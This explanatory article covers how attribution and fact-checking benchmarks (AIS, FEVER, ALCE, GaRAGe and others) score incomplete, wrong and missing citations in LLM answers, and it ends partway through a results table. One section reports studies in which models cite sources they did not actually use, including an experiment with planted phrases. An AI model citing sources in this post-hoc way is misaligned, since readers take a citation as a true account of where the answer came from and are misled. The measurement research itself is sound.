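# Whether cited evidence is sufficient: how attribution benchmarks score incomplete, wrong and missing citations

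## What it means for a citation to support a claim

A large language model (LLM) that answers questions from documents can attach a citation to each sentence, usually a number that points to the passage where a reader should find the evidence. An attribution benchmark tests how good those citations are. It consists of questions, documents to answer them from, and a rule for scoring each answer's citations. The rule is the hard part, because a citation can point to a real document on the right topic that establishes half of the sentence but not the whole.

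Most systems of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component takes the user's question, fetches a handful of passages from a collection such as Wikipedia, and adds them to the prompt from which the model writes its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the method and listed provenance (tracing an output back to its source) among the open problems. Sometimes the user supplies the documents instead, such as a contract to summarise, and no search takes place. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, points out that RAG does not produce citations by itself, so the developer has to add a mechanism for them. Citations point to a whole document in 43% of the surveyed studies, a paragraph in 40%, and a single sentence in 12%. In 64% of the studies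 a claim can carry several citations, which matters because the evidence for one sentence is often spread across more than one passage or document.

Citations let readers check claims. A reader who doubts a claim (the unit under test, usually one sentence) follows the citation markers, reads the cited evidence and decides whether it supports the claim. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) is named for the case where an answer is right but its citations are incomplete. The reader must then search for the missing evidence or discard a useful answer.

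In practice, readers seldom check citations. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots of mid-2025. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but a separate experiment on trust raises the same concern. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants who checked citations trusted the answers less, and when the citations they checked were random, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Bad citations therefore probably do the most harm to readers who never open them, so someone else has to check them.

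### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021), from Google Research, provides the usual definition of support, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A claim *s* is attributable to cited evidence *E* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the statement "according to *E*, *s*".

A worked example for AIS is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The evidence is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of release (November 1968). The paragraph doesn't state his age, but subtracting the dates gives 25, so the claim passes. AIS allows inference, including arithmetic and reasoning across several passages.

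The claim also has to make sense on its own. Nobody can check "he was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is, so annotators judge a paraphrase with the context filled in. In the human studies, annotators first rated, with the source hidden, whether they could understand the output, because people tend to forgive vague wording when they can see the source. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported *all* of the information in the output. An output failed if the source supported only most of it, or if a detail differed slightly from the source.

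AIS measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If the Wikipedia paragraph had the wrong birth year, a claim that gave the wrong age based on that year would still be attributable to it. Rashkin and colleagues treat source quality as a separate measurement.

Buchmann and Gurevych give a harder example. A user asks when the coup attempt in the capital of the DR Congo took place, and the model answers 28 March 2004. Document 2 identifies Kinshasa as the capital, document 4 reports a coup attempt in Kinshasa on that date, and document 3 is irrelevant. The answer passes the "according to" test if it cites both documents 2 and 4. If it cites only document 4, the reader can see the date and the city but not that Kinshasa is the capital.

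Many readers already know that Kinshasa is the capital, and AIS does not clearly settle whether document 4 is enough for them. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to apply the test strictly, without assumptions beyond the text, but they concede that background knowledge varies and will affect judgements. One of their difficult cases is the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, with the running times of three films as evidence (178, 179 and 201 minutes). The sum is right, but the annotator has to know that those three films make up the trilogy. Buchmann and Gurevych take the strict view that the model should cite document 2 even if it learned the capital in training, and the definitions below are also strict.

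### Sufficient, necessary, minimal

Cited evidence *E* is *sufficient* for a claim *s* if *E* entails *s*, meaning that *s* follows from *E* without outside knowledge. An item *e* is *necessary within E* if *E* entails *s* but *E* without *e* does not. A *minimal evidence set* is a sufficient set in which every item is necessary.

For the coup claim, {2, 4} is a minimal evidence set. The set {2, 3, 4} is sufficient but not minimal, because document 3 isn't needed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked out this logic for fact-checking in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*. Adding documents to a minimal set leaves the claim fully supported, while removing some leaves it partially supported, meaning that the evidence establishes some of the claim but not all. They set aside contradicting evidence. If the set also included a document that dated the coup attempt to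 a different day, it would be unclear what "according to *E*" meant.

Under the rule about taking documents away, document 2 alone partially supports the coup claim, even though it contains nothing about a coup. Li and colleagues acknowledge that partial support is hard to define precisely and that it was the hardest label for their LLM to predict.

It is harder to say which sources are necessary when they repeat each other. Suppose a document 5 also identifies Kinshasa as the capital. Then {2, 4} and {4, 5} are both minimal, and within {2, 4, 5} neither document 2 nor document 5 is necessary. Suppose a document 6 also repeats the report of the coup attempt, including the date. There are now four minimal sets, {2, 4}, {2, 6}, {4, 5} and {5, 6}, and no single document is necessary within the whole collection. Whether a source is necessary therefore depends on which other sources are in the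 collection. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of web research systems, has this problem with its "source necessity" score, which is the smallest number of sources that together cover every supported statement, divided by the number of sources listed. In its worked example, sources 1, 2 and 3 cover everything, and so do sources 2, 3 and 4. The score is 3/5 either way, but it doesn't show whether source 1 or source 4 is redundant.

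"Minimal" can also mean "smallest", which is a different requirement. If a document 7 contained both facts, {7} would be the smallest sufficient set, but {2, 4} would still be minimal in the sense above. The search procedure of Li and colleagues starts with single documents and stops at the first set size that works, so it would return only {7}.

Li and colleagues observe that annotators easily find one plausible set of evidence but struggle to find the rest, disagree about which set to propose, and often add extra sentences for context. Gold labels (human annotations of which evidence is correct) therefore tend to record some of the valid sets and miss others.

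### Ways for a citation to go wrong

Here is what can happen to the coup claim:

- No citation. The claim stands bare, although documents 2 and 4 were in the prompt.
- A source that does not exist. The answer cites document 25 when there are only 20, or an invented news article. This is a fabricated citation.
- An irrelevant source. The answer cites document 3.
- A contradicting source. The answer cites a document that puts the coup attempt on another date.
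- Partial support. The answer cites document 4 and omits document 2.
- Padding. The answer cites documents 2, 3 and 4, and the reader has to work through document 3 to discover that it contributes nothing.

Partial support is the easiest of these to miss because so much of the answer matches the cited passage. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer stating that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*. The cited passage names the film and lists Ledger among its stars, but it doesn't say that he plays Patrick.

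A single sentence can also contain more than one citation error. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer about how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations on the title and the word "novel", but none on "three months", the only thing the user wanted to know.

In recent measurements, fabricated citations are much rarer than citations to real sources that don't fully support the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers 5,140 citations of numbered legal norms by 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% cited real norms that did not support the claim, and only 1.6% cited norms that did not exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B. These labels do not separate out partial support, which was the largest category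 in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research questions. *OpenBioRQ* reports on 4,649 citations to real sources by GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. All of them would pass a check that only tested whether the source exists, but 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did not support it.

Cutting padding from a citation risks removing evidence the reader needs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that a citation to a single sentence can omit something essential, forcing the reader to search the surrounding text. They propose citing sentence fragments that are short but still sufficient.

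### Turning errors into scores

Two ratios do most of the work. With gold labels, *precision* is the share of cited items that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct items that the answer cites. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. Suppose the gold labels for the coup claim are documents 2 and 4, and document 5 is the unlabelled one that repeats the fact about the capital:

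| Documents cited | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | yes |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | no |
| 3, 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |
| 4, 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |

The bottom row is the troubling one. Documents 4 and 5 prove the claim, yet they score the same as documents 3 and 4, which don't, and worse than document 4 alone. The fault lies partly in the gold labels, which omit a valid alternative, and partly in counting documents one at a time when the claim needs a particular combination. (Some benchmarks use softer labels, separating evidence that an answer must cite from evidence that it may cite.)

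Recall also commonly means the share of claims whose citations fully support them. Suppose ten claims each need two documents. One model cites one of the two documents for every claim, while another cites both documents for five claims and nothing for the other five. Counted by documents, both models have a recall of 50%. Counted by claims, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%. Precision can likewise mean either the share of citations that match the gold labels or the share that contribute support.

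To count claims, a person or a model must decide whether *E* entails *s*. An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs one of three labels: entailment, contradiction or neutral. For citations, the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) renames the three labels "attributable", "contradictory" and "extrapolatory". *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) reduces the output to 1 or 0 and calls the result AutoAIS. It uses AutoAIS as a substitute for the human AIS rating but keeps human ratings as the gold standard. An LLM judge can also make this decision, following a written prompt that can ask for finer labels such as partial support.

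A citation's score depends on whether the scorer checks the cited documents separately or together. Given only document 2 or only document 4, a strict entailment model should label the coup claim "neutral". The claim follows only from the two texts together, so a scorer that required full support from each citation would reject a perfect answer. Joining the texts, however, lets unnecessary citations through, and catching them takes a second pass with one document left out. The result also depends on the judge. In *OpenBioRQ*, a GLM model judged 15.9% of citations unsupported, while an Opus model judged 10.6% unsupported.

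### Evidence that supports and evidence the model used

None of these scores measures where the answer came from. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write that from memory and then attach whichever passage looks suitable. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They separate the *correctness* of a citation (the document supports the claim) from its *faithfulness*, which also requires that the document causally affected the claim. Readers can't tell from the text of an answer whether a correct citation is also faithful.

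One experiment tested whether a model cites the documents it used to write its answer. Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG, answered real search questions with citations. The researchers then added a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and ran the model again. A model that cites the documents it uses should ignore the added words. Among the answers that repeated the original phrase, Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was chosen at random, and 57% of the time when it was one that the model had rated relevant but left uncited.

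The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared each result with a run without the planted words. For relevant but uncited passages, they got 14.0% on questions from the same source and 2.9% on a set of web passages. They also counted every claim, including those where the planted phrase did not reappear, so the gap between 57% and 14% reflects the scoring as well as the model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After they pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

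van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They swapped internal activations between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one, and the decision to cite turned out to lean heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the document and in the question.

Whether the model got its answer from the cited source arguably matters little to a reader who opens documents 2 and 4, since they can confirm the date of the coup attempt there. It matters more to the many readers who never click and who take the citation as a sign that the model used the source. Most citation benchmarks score only support, which anyone can judge from the answer and the documents. Testing whether the model used the source requires repeated runs or access to the model's internals.

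## Fact-checking: requiring a complete set of evidence

Researchers in automated fact-checking had to decide what counts as enough evidence years before chatbots started citing sources. Unlike in RAG, the claim already exists, and the system has to find the sentences that support or refute it. The scoring problem is much the same, because a system can find half of the evidence and still guess the right verdict.

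Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, made complete evidence a condition of success. FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered many of them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one entity for another. In a separate step, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from checked it against the opening sections of Wikipedia articles and chose one of three labels:

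- Supported: the selected sentences alone give strong reason to believe the claim.
- Refuted: the selected sentences alone give strong reason to believe that the claim is false.
- NotEnoughInfo: nothing in Wikipedia settles the claim either way.

Annotators had to judge claims without using their own knowledge. A sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships. The guidelines recommended NotEnoughInfo for that claim unless the annotator found more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship.

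For supported and refuted claims in FEVER, annotators recorded the evidence as sets of sentences. Each set is meant to be minimal, and a claim can have several sets, any one of which is enough. About one claim in six (16.82%) needs two or more sentences in combination, and 12.15% need sentences from more than one page. For most claims, a complete set is a single sentence, so a system can't retrieve only part of it.

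### The FEVER score

A system submits a label and a list of sentences. On a supported or refuted claim, it earns a point only if the label is right and the list contains at least one complete set. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, write the evidence condition as a formula:

*C* = 1 if some set *A* in 𝒜 satisfies *A* ⊆ *P*, and *C* = 0 otherwise.

Here 𝒜 is the collection of evidence sets that annotators recorded for the claim, and *P* is the set of sentences that the system found. For a NotEnoughInfo claim, only the label matters. The FEVER score is the share of claims that earn a point. The official scoring program counts only the first five sentences the system lists, so a system can't pass by submitting a whole article.

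Take the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Sentence 1, from the article on the riots, places them in Los Angeles County. Sentence 2, from the article on the county, describes it as the most populous in the country. Suppose that {1, 2} is the only recorded set. The last column gives the ordinary F1 over sentences, for comparison:

| Label submitted | Sentences submitted | FEVER point | F1 |
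|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1, 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Supported | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Supported | 1, 2 and three irrelevant ones | 1 | 0.57 |
| Supported | 2 and four irrelevant ones | 0 | 0.29 |
| NotEnoughInfo | 1, 2 | 0 | 1.00 |

Sentence 1 alone gets no credit because it doesn't give the county's population rank. Adding three irrelevant sentences to the complete set doesn't lower the FEVER score, because the complete set is still among the five. F1 ranks the lone sentence above the padded list, and the FEVER score reverses that order. The FEVER order is better for a reader who wants to verify the claim, since a missing sentence does more harm than padding. However, the FEVER score gives no partial credit, so on claims that need two sentences, a system that always finds one scores no better than a system that finds neither.

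The 2018 results are dated, but they show how much the evidence condition lowered accuracy. Thorne and colleagues built a baseline that selected five articles by word similarity, then five sentences from those articles, and classified the claim. It chose the right label for 50.91% of test claims. With the evidence condition, its accuracy fell to 31.87%, slightly below the 33.33% a system would get by answering NotEnoughInfo every time.

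Incomplete gold labels, rather than bad evidence, explain part of that gap. Thorne and colleagues asked expert annotators to search all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence usable as evidence. The regular annotators had found only 72.36% of this evidence. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them entries from his filmography. In a manual check of 961 predictions scored as wrong, the baseline had retrieved evidence missing from the gold labels in 21.85% of cases. Alternative evidence sets therefore prevent a valid substitute from being scored as an error only if an annotator has recorded that substitute.

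*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a July 2018 competition among 23 teams, in which the best FEVER score was 64.21%. The second-place team scored 62.52%, although only 22% of the sentences it submitted matched the gold labels. The fourth-place team got 92% of its sentences right but scored 57.36%, because it found complete evidence for only half of the claims that needed it. Volunteers later reviewed evidence for 618 claims that at least one system had got wrong and found 308 more valid evidence sets. They also found that Wikipedia had enough information to settle 87 claims labelled NotEnoughInfo.

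Much newer language models can fail even with complete evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues (November 2026) ran Qwen 3.5, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 293 claims from FEVER and two related datasets. They first let it search only small collections of annotated evidence, where it was hard to miss anything. The model received a complete set for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. Yet the overall system labelled 34 supported or refuted claims "not enough information", and the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18 it gave a verdict, but automatic validation rules, which require a passage to back every verdict, overturned it. One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this but entered "supported" as its verdict, so the rules found no supporting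 passage and replaced the verdict.

### Taking evidence away

The FEVER score measures whether a system found a complete set of evidence, but not whether it can recognise an incomplete one, since FEVER contains no claims with a piece of the evidence deliberately missing. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) made such cases in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* by deleting parts of good evidence. They trained three small language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC. HoVer's claims need two to four sentences from different Wikipedia articles, and VitaminC uses Wikipedia edits that change a fact.

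Atanasova and colleagues started from claims that all three models labelled correctly with the full evidence. A program then deleted a whole sentence from the evidence or an optional part of one, such as a date, number, adverb or subordinate clause, while keeping the rest grammatical. Three annotators judged whether the remaining text was still enough to support or refute the claim, without using their own knowledge. If it wasn't, the correct label became NotEnoughInfo. For example, the claim "Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for Natural Born Killers" is supported by a sentence that describes the screenplay as "heavily revised" by him and others. Without "heavily", the sentence shows only that he revised it.

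The models detected 63% of the omissions that mattered when the missing piece was a date, but only 21% when it was an adverb. Missing numbers were nearly as easy to detect as dates, and missing subordinate clauses were nearly as hard as adverbs. Dates may be easier because a date in the claim is obviously unsupported when the evidence has none, whereas evidence that lacks only an adverb still looks like a match.

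Their errors also ran mostly in one direction. The test set held 1,000 items where all three models still found the evidence sufficient, 1,000 where all three found it insufficient, and 1,000 where they disagreed. When the models agreed that something was missing, the annotators confirmed it in 972 cases out of 1,000. When the models agreed that nothing important was missing, the annotators found the evidence insufficient in 430 cases out of 1,000. (Because the three groups are the same size by design, 43% is not the rate at which the models would miss omissions in general.)

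The models wrongly accepted incomplete evidence more often when a whole sentence was missing than when a phrase was. Among the HoVer items that all three models accepted, the evidence was insufficient in 156 of 200 cases after a sentence was deleted and in 55 of 200 after a phrase was deleted. Part of this difference arises because deleting a sentence made the HoVer evidence insufficient more often in the first place (543 of 600 cases, against 405 for phrases). The weakness still matters for citations, because an answer that cites only one of the two documents it needs is missing evidence in the same way, and a checker with this weakness would accept it.

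When Atanasova and colleagues added examples with deleted evidence to the training data, BERT's F1 on the HoVer part of the new test rose from 58 to 75. The models could learn to spot missing evidence, at least to some extent, but standard training had given them few examples of it.

### Building "not enough information" examples

NotEnoughInfo claims in FEVER come with no evidence, because the annotators found none. Training a classifier on these claims therefore requires choosing sentences to use in place of evidence. Thorne and colleagues tried both random Wikipedia sentences and sentences from the article most similar to the claim.

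In a test that supplied the correct evidence for supported and refuted claims, the best classifier reached 88.00% accuracy when its training used random sentences as the text for NotEnoughInfo claims, and 80.82% when it used sentences from similar articles. In the full system, which had to search for the text, sentences from similar articles gave the better result, 32.57% against 23.53% with the evidence condition applied. The classifier trained with random sentences had learned to answer NotEnoughInfo when the text was off topic. Search results are rarely off topic, so it mistook related but uninformative sentences for support or refutation.

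Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, turned this observation into a controlled experiment. They used SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims checked against the abstracts of papers, and built five versions of it. The versions had comparable supported and refuted claims and differed in the text that accompanied the "not enough information" claims. Qiu and colleagues trained a classifier called DeBERTa on each version, and also on a mixture of all five. They then tested it on 54 hard cases, in which human annotators had confirmed that the text was related to the claim but did not settle it:

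| Text paired with "not enough information" claims in training | Hard cases recognised |
|---|---|
| A fixed "no evidence" placeholder | 0% |
| Non-evidence sentences from predictable positions in a document | 0% |
| Text about something else | 21.6% |
| Non-evidence text from a paper cited for the claim | 67.9% |
| Insufficient text with many of the claim's words, found by keyword search | 69.1% |
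| All five mixed | 91.5% |

The classifier trained on placeholders had the most extreme results. It got a perfect F1 of 1.000 for the "not enough information" label when tested on more placeholders, but 0.000 when tested on either kind of related text, because it never chose that label there. Two other classifiers, RoBERTa and SciBERT, got the same two scores, as did repeated training runs with different random seeds.

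Absent or off-topic evidence is a poor test because a model can pass it without judging sufficiency. The placeholders for absent evidence were two tokens long on average, so a model can detect them by length. Unrelated text is long but shares few words with the claim, so a model can detect it by word overlap. Near-sufficient evidence has a normal length, the right topic and often the right names, so a model that relies on overlap will mistake it for support. After training on unrelated text, DeBERTa labelled 57.4% of the hard cases "supported".

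Larger models can also fail in this way. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024, recognised 96.3% of the hard cases with no extra training, but only 1.1% after fine-tuning on the placeholder version. The first figure is somewhat inflated because, before fine-tuning, the model overused the label "not enough information", choosing it for 45.3% of all test items when the true share was 34.5%.

Some datasets use harder material. *Check-COVID* (2023), a set of claims from news articles about COVID-19, pairs a claim with a sentence from the cited abstract that the annotator did not choose as evidence. However, that sentence might still support or refute the claim. When Qiu and colleagues had people check 250 of their own candidate hard cases, the evidence in 10.8% of them did so.

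Only 31 of the 195 hard cases confirmed by this check contained partial evidence for the claim, so most are unlike an answer that cites only part of the evidence it needs. Another 102 were near misses and 62 shared only the broad topic, though the two annotators often disagreed about which category applied. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models learn the wrong lesson from easy examples, but much weaker evidence about partial support. Qiu and colleagues also tried HoVer claims with one required fact removed, and a placeholder-trained model again scored zero, but nobody had checked those examples by hand.

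The same effect may have occurred in the Qwen 3.5 experiment of Pavlíček and colleagues. In their small collections, 39 of the 65 "not enough information" claims from the two Wikipedia datasets had no text on their subject, so the right answer was easy. When they switched to full collections, which had 20.8 million passages for Wikipedia, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points depending on the dataset. On Wikipedia, the loss was in the "not enough information" claims. A search through all of Wikipedia nearly always returns something on topic, which would explain this loss, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

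Qiu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report how they built each such example, a separate score for each construction method, and how often a model labels insufficient evidence "supported". The last number matters most for citations, and an average over easy and hard examples hides it.

### Whether the retrieved text can answer the question

Fact-checking starts with a fixed claim, whereas RAG starts with a question, and the retrieved text may not support any good answer to it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context *C* as sufficient for a question *Q* if and only if there is an answer *A′* that is plausible given the information in *C*.

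An entailment test checks whether a particular answer follows from the text. Context is sufficient if *some* answer would pass that test, so a rater can judge sufficiency before the model has written anything. If the model's answer follows from the text, the context must have been sufficient. But sufficient context doesn't guarantee that the model's answer will follow from it, because the model can misread the text.

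Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context gives only his city, Paris. The context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. As with the "according to" test, a context can pass even if it gives the wrong country.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 questions by hand and sorted the models' responses into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers (which they call hallucinations). All of the models date from 2024:

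| Model | Context | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

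The insufficient rows cover only 52 questions, so each question changes the scores by about two points, but the pattern is still clear enough. These models mostly answered correctly when the evidence was sufficient, but when it wasn't, Gemini and Claude gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time.

On three larger question sets, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the contexts (it matched the human labels on 93% of the 115 questions). The strongest models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context, according to the paper's summary. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, filled one gap in a chain of facts, or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. An accuracy score counts all of these as successes, but they are a problem for citations because the retrieved text cannot fully support the answer.

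Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would discard those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when it should abstain. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10%. The compromise is sensible for a system that only has to be correct, but less suitable for one that is meant to provide a source for every claim.

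### Declining when the evidence is inadequate

*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests the same skill on long answers. It has 2,366 questions with more than 35,000 passages from the web and from private collections such as company emails. Professional annotators labelled every passage, using separate labels for passages that answer the question, give related information, are outdated or are irrelevant. They then wrote a cited answer from the relevant passages. For 427 questions the passages were inadequate, and the correct response is to say so (a "deflection").

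The models, again from 2024, rarely declined to answer the 427 questions that lacked adequate passages. GPT-4o did best, declining 31.1%, so it answered roughly 294 that it should have declined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 25.3% and Mistral 5.2%. No model declined more than 3.3% of the questions that did have adequate passages, so excessive caution was not the problem.

GPT-4o abstained about twice as often in Joren and colleagues' experiment. The two tests used different versions of the model, different prompts and different questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Answer length probably matters too, because a model writing a couple of hundred words can always summarise whatever it was given, while one that has to name a person or date either finds it or doesn't.

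Other GaRAGe scores fit that explanation. Sorodoc and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether every sentence of an answer was supported, first by any of the supplied passages and then by the relevant ones alone. The share of fully supported answers fell from 81% to 68% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 68% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some answers were therefore fully supported only when outdated or irrelevant passages counted as evidence.

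GaRAGe also scores citations against those in the human-written answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Amazon's small Nova Micro model tied for the highest F1, at 58.9%. Nova Micro declined only 7.0% of the questions it should have declined.

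## ALCE: scoring citations by entailment

FEVER and GaRAGe score evidence against labels that annotators made in advance. Nobody can label evidence in advance for a search engine that might cite any page on the web, so someone has to read the cited pages and judge them. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had 34 crowdworkers do this for four engines that answer in prose with numbered citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat.

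Each engine received 1,450 questions in February and March 2023, including old Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Annotators treated each sentence as a claim unless it asserted nothing about the outside world, such as "Would you like to learn more?" They required a citation for every claim, even an obvious one such as that the Pope is Catholic. They then applied the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues to each sentence and all of its cited pages together.

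Recall in this audit is the share of those sentences that their citations fully support. Precision is the share of the answer's citations that count, which annotators determined by also judging each citation separately as giving full, partial or no support. A citation that gives full support always counts, while one that gives partial support counts only if the sentence's citations jointly support all of it and none of them does so alone.

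Suppose a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count. If the answer cites only the page on cardiovascular health, the sentence fails on recall and the citation fails on precision, even though the page supports half of the sentence. If the answer cites both pages and a third that covers both benefits, only the third counts.

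| Engine (early 2023) | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Average recall is 51.5% and average precision is 74.5%. YouChat often gave no citations, and without it the average recall would be 65.0%, which still leaves about a third of the sentences without full support.

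The engines with the most precise citations got the lowest ratings for usefulness (a correlation of −0.96). This is based on only four engines, so it is weak evidence of a general rule, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources. Copied text nearly always matches its source, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate sentences about biological evolution.

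### How ALCE replaces the annotators

Human audits are expensive, and nobody can rerun one on a new model overnight. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated a similar scoring method. Their benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), requires a system to search a fixed collection of passages, write an answer and cite the passages that support each statement. It takes about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets:

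- ASQA has ambiguous factual questions that need several short answers. For example, the US broke away from England in 1776 or in 1783, depending on whether the question means the declaration of independence or the peace treaty. The collection is Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages.
- QAMPARI has questions with lists as answers, such as the films that feature the actress Gong Li. It also uses Wikipedia.
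- ELI5 has "how", "why" and "what" questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The collection is 899 million passages from the web.

Every passage in ALCE is 100 words long, whereas Bing Chat cited entire web pages. Short passages are easier for people to check, and more of them fit into a prompt. This mattered in 2023, when the main version of ChatGPT in the experiments could fit only five passages.

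A program splits each answer into sentences and collects the citations attached to each one, up to three per sentence. (In QAMPARI, each item in the list is a statement.) An entailment model called TRUE then takes the annotator's place. It has 11 billion parameters, and its training data includes FEVER. Let φ(*E*, *s*) be 1 if TRUE decides that the evidence *E* entails the statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. The scoring has three steps:

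1. Join all the passages that *s* cites into one text, *E*. The recall of *s* is 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(*E*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
2. Test each citation *c*. It is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*E* without *c*, *s*) = 1, meaning that *c* fails alone and the remaining citations suffice without it.
3. The precision of *c* is 1 if *s* has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

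An answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations. Precision depends on recall because the test for irrelevance can miss useless citations when the statement lacks support. If a statement's only citation is useless, removing it leaves no evidence to entail the statement, so the test would not label the citation "irrelevant".

Take the coup claim again, which needs document 2 for the capital and document 4 for the coup attempt and its date. Suppose an answer cites both, along with the irrelevant document 3, and TRUE makes no mistakes. The joined text entails the claim, so recall is 1. Precision takes two more checks for each citation:

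| Citation tested | Enough alone? | Are the other two enough? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document 2 | no | no (3 and 4) | 1 |
| Document 3 | no | yes (2 and 4) | 0 |
| Document 4 | no | no (2 and 3) | 1 |

The answer gets a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/3. If it had cited only documents 3 and 4, their joined text would not have identified the capital. Recall would then be 0, and both citations would have a precision of 0, including the one that gives the date.

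### The 2023 results and the human check

The first scores are now mainly of historical interest. Each cell gives citation recall, then citation precision, in percent:

| System (2023) | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, five passages | 73.6 / 72.5 | 20.5 / 20.9 | 51.1 / 50.0 |
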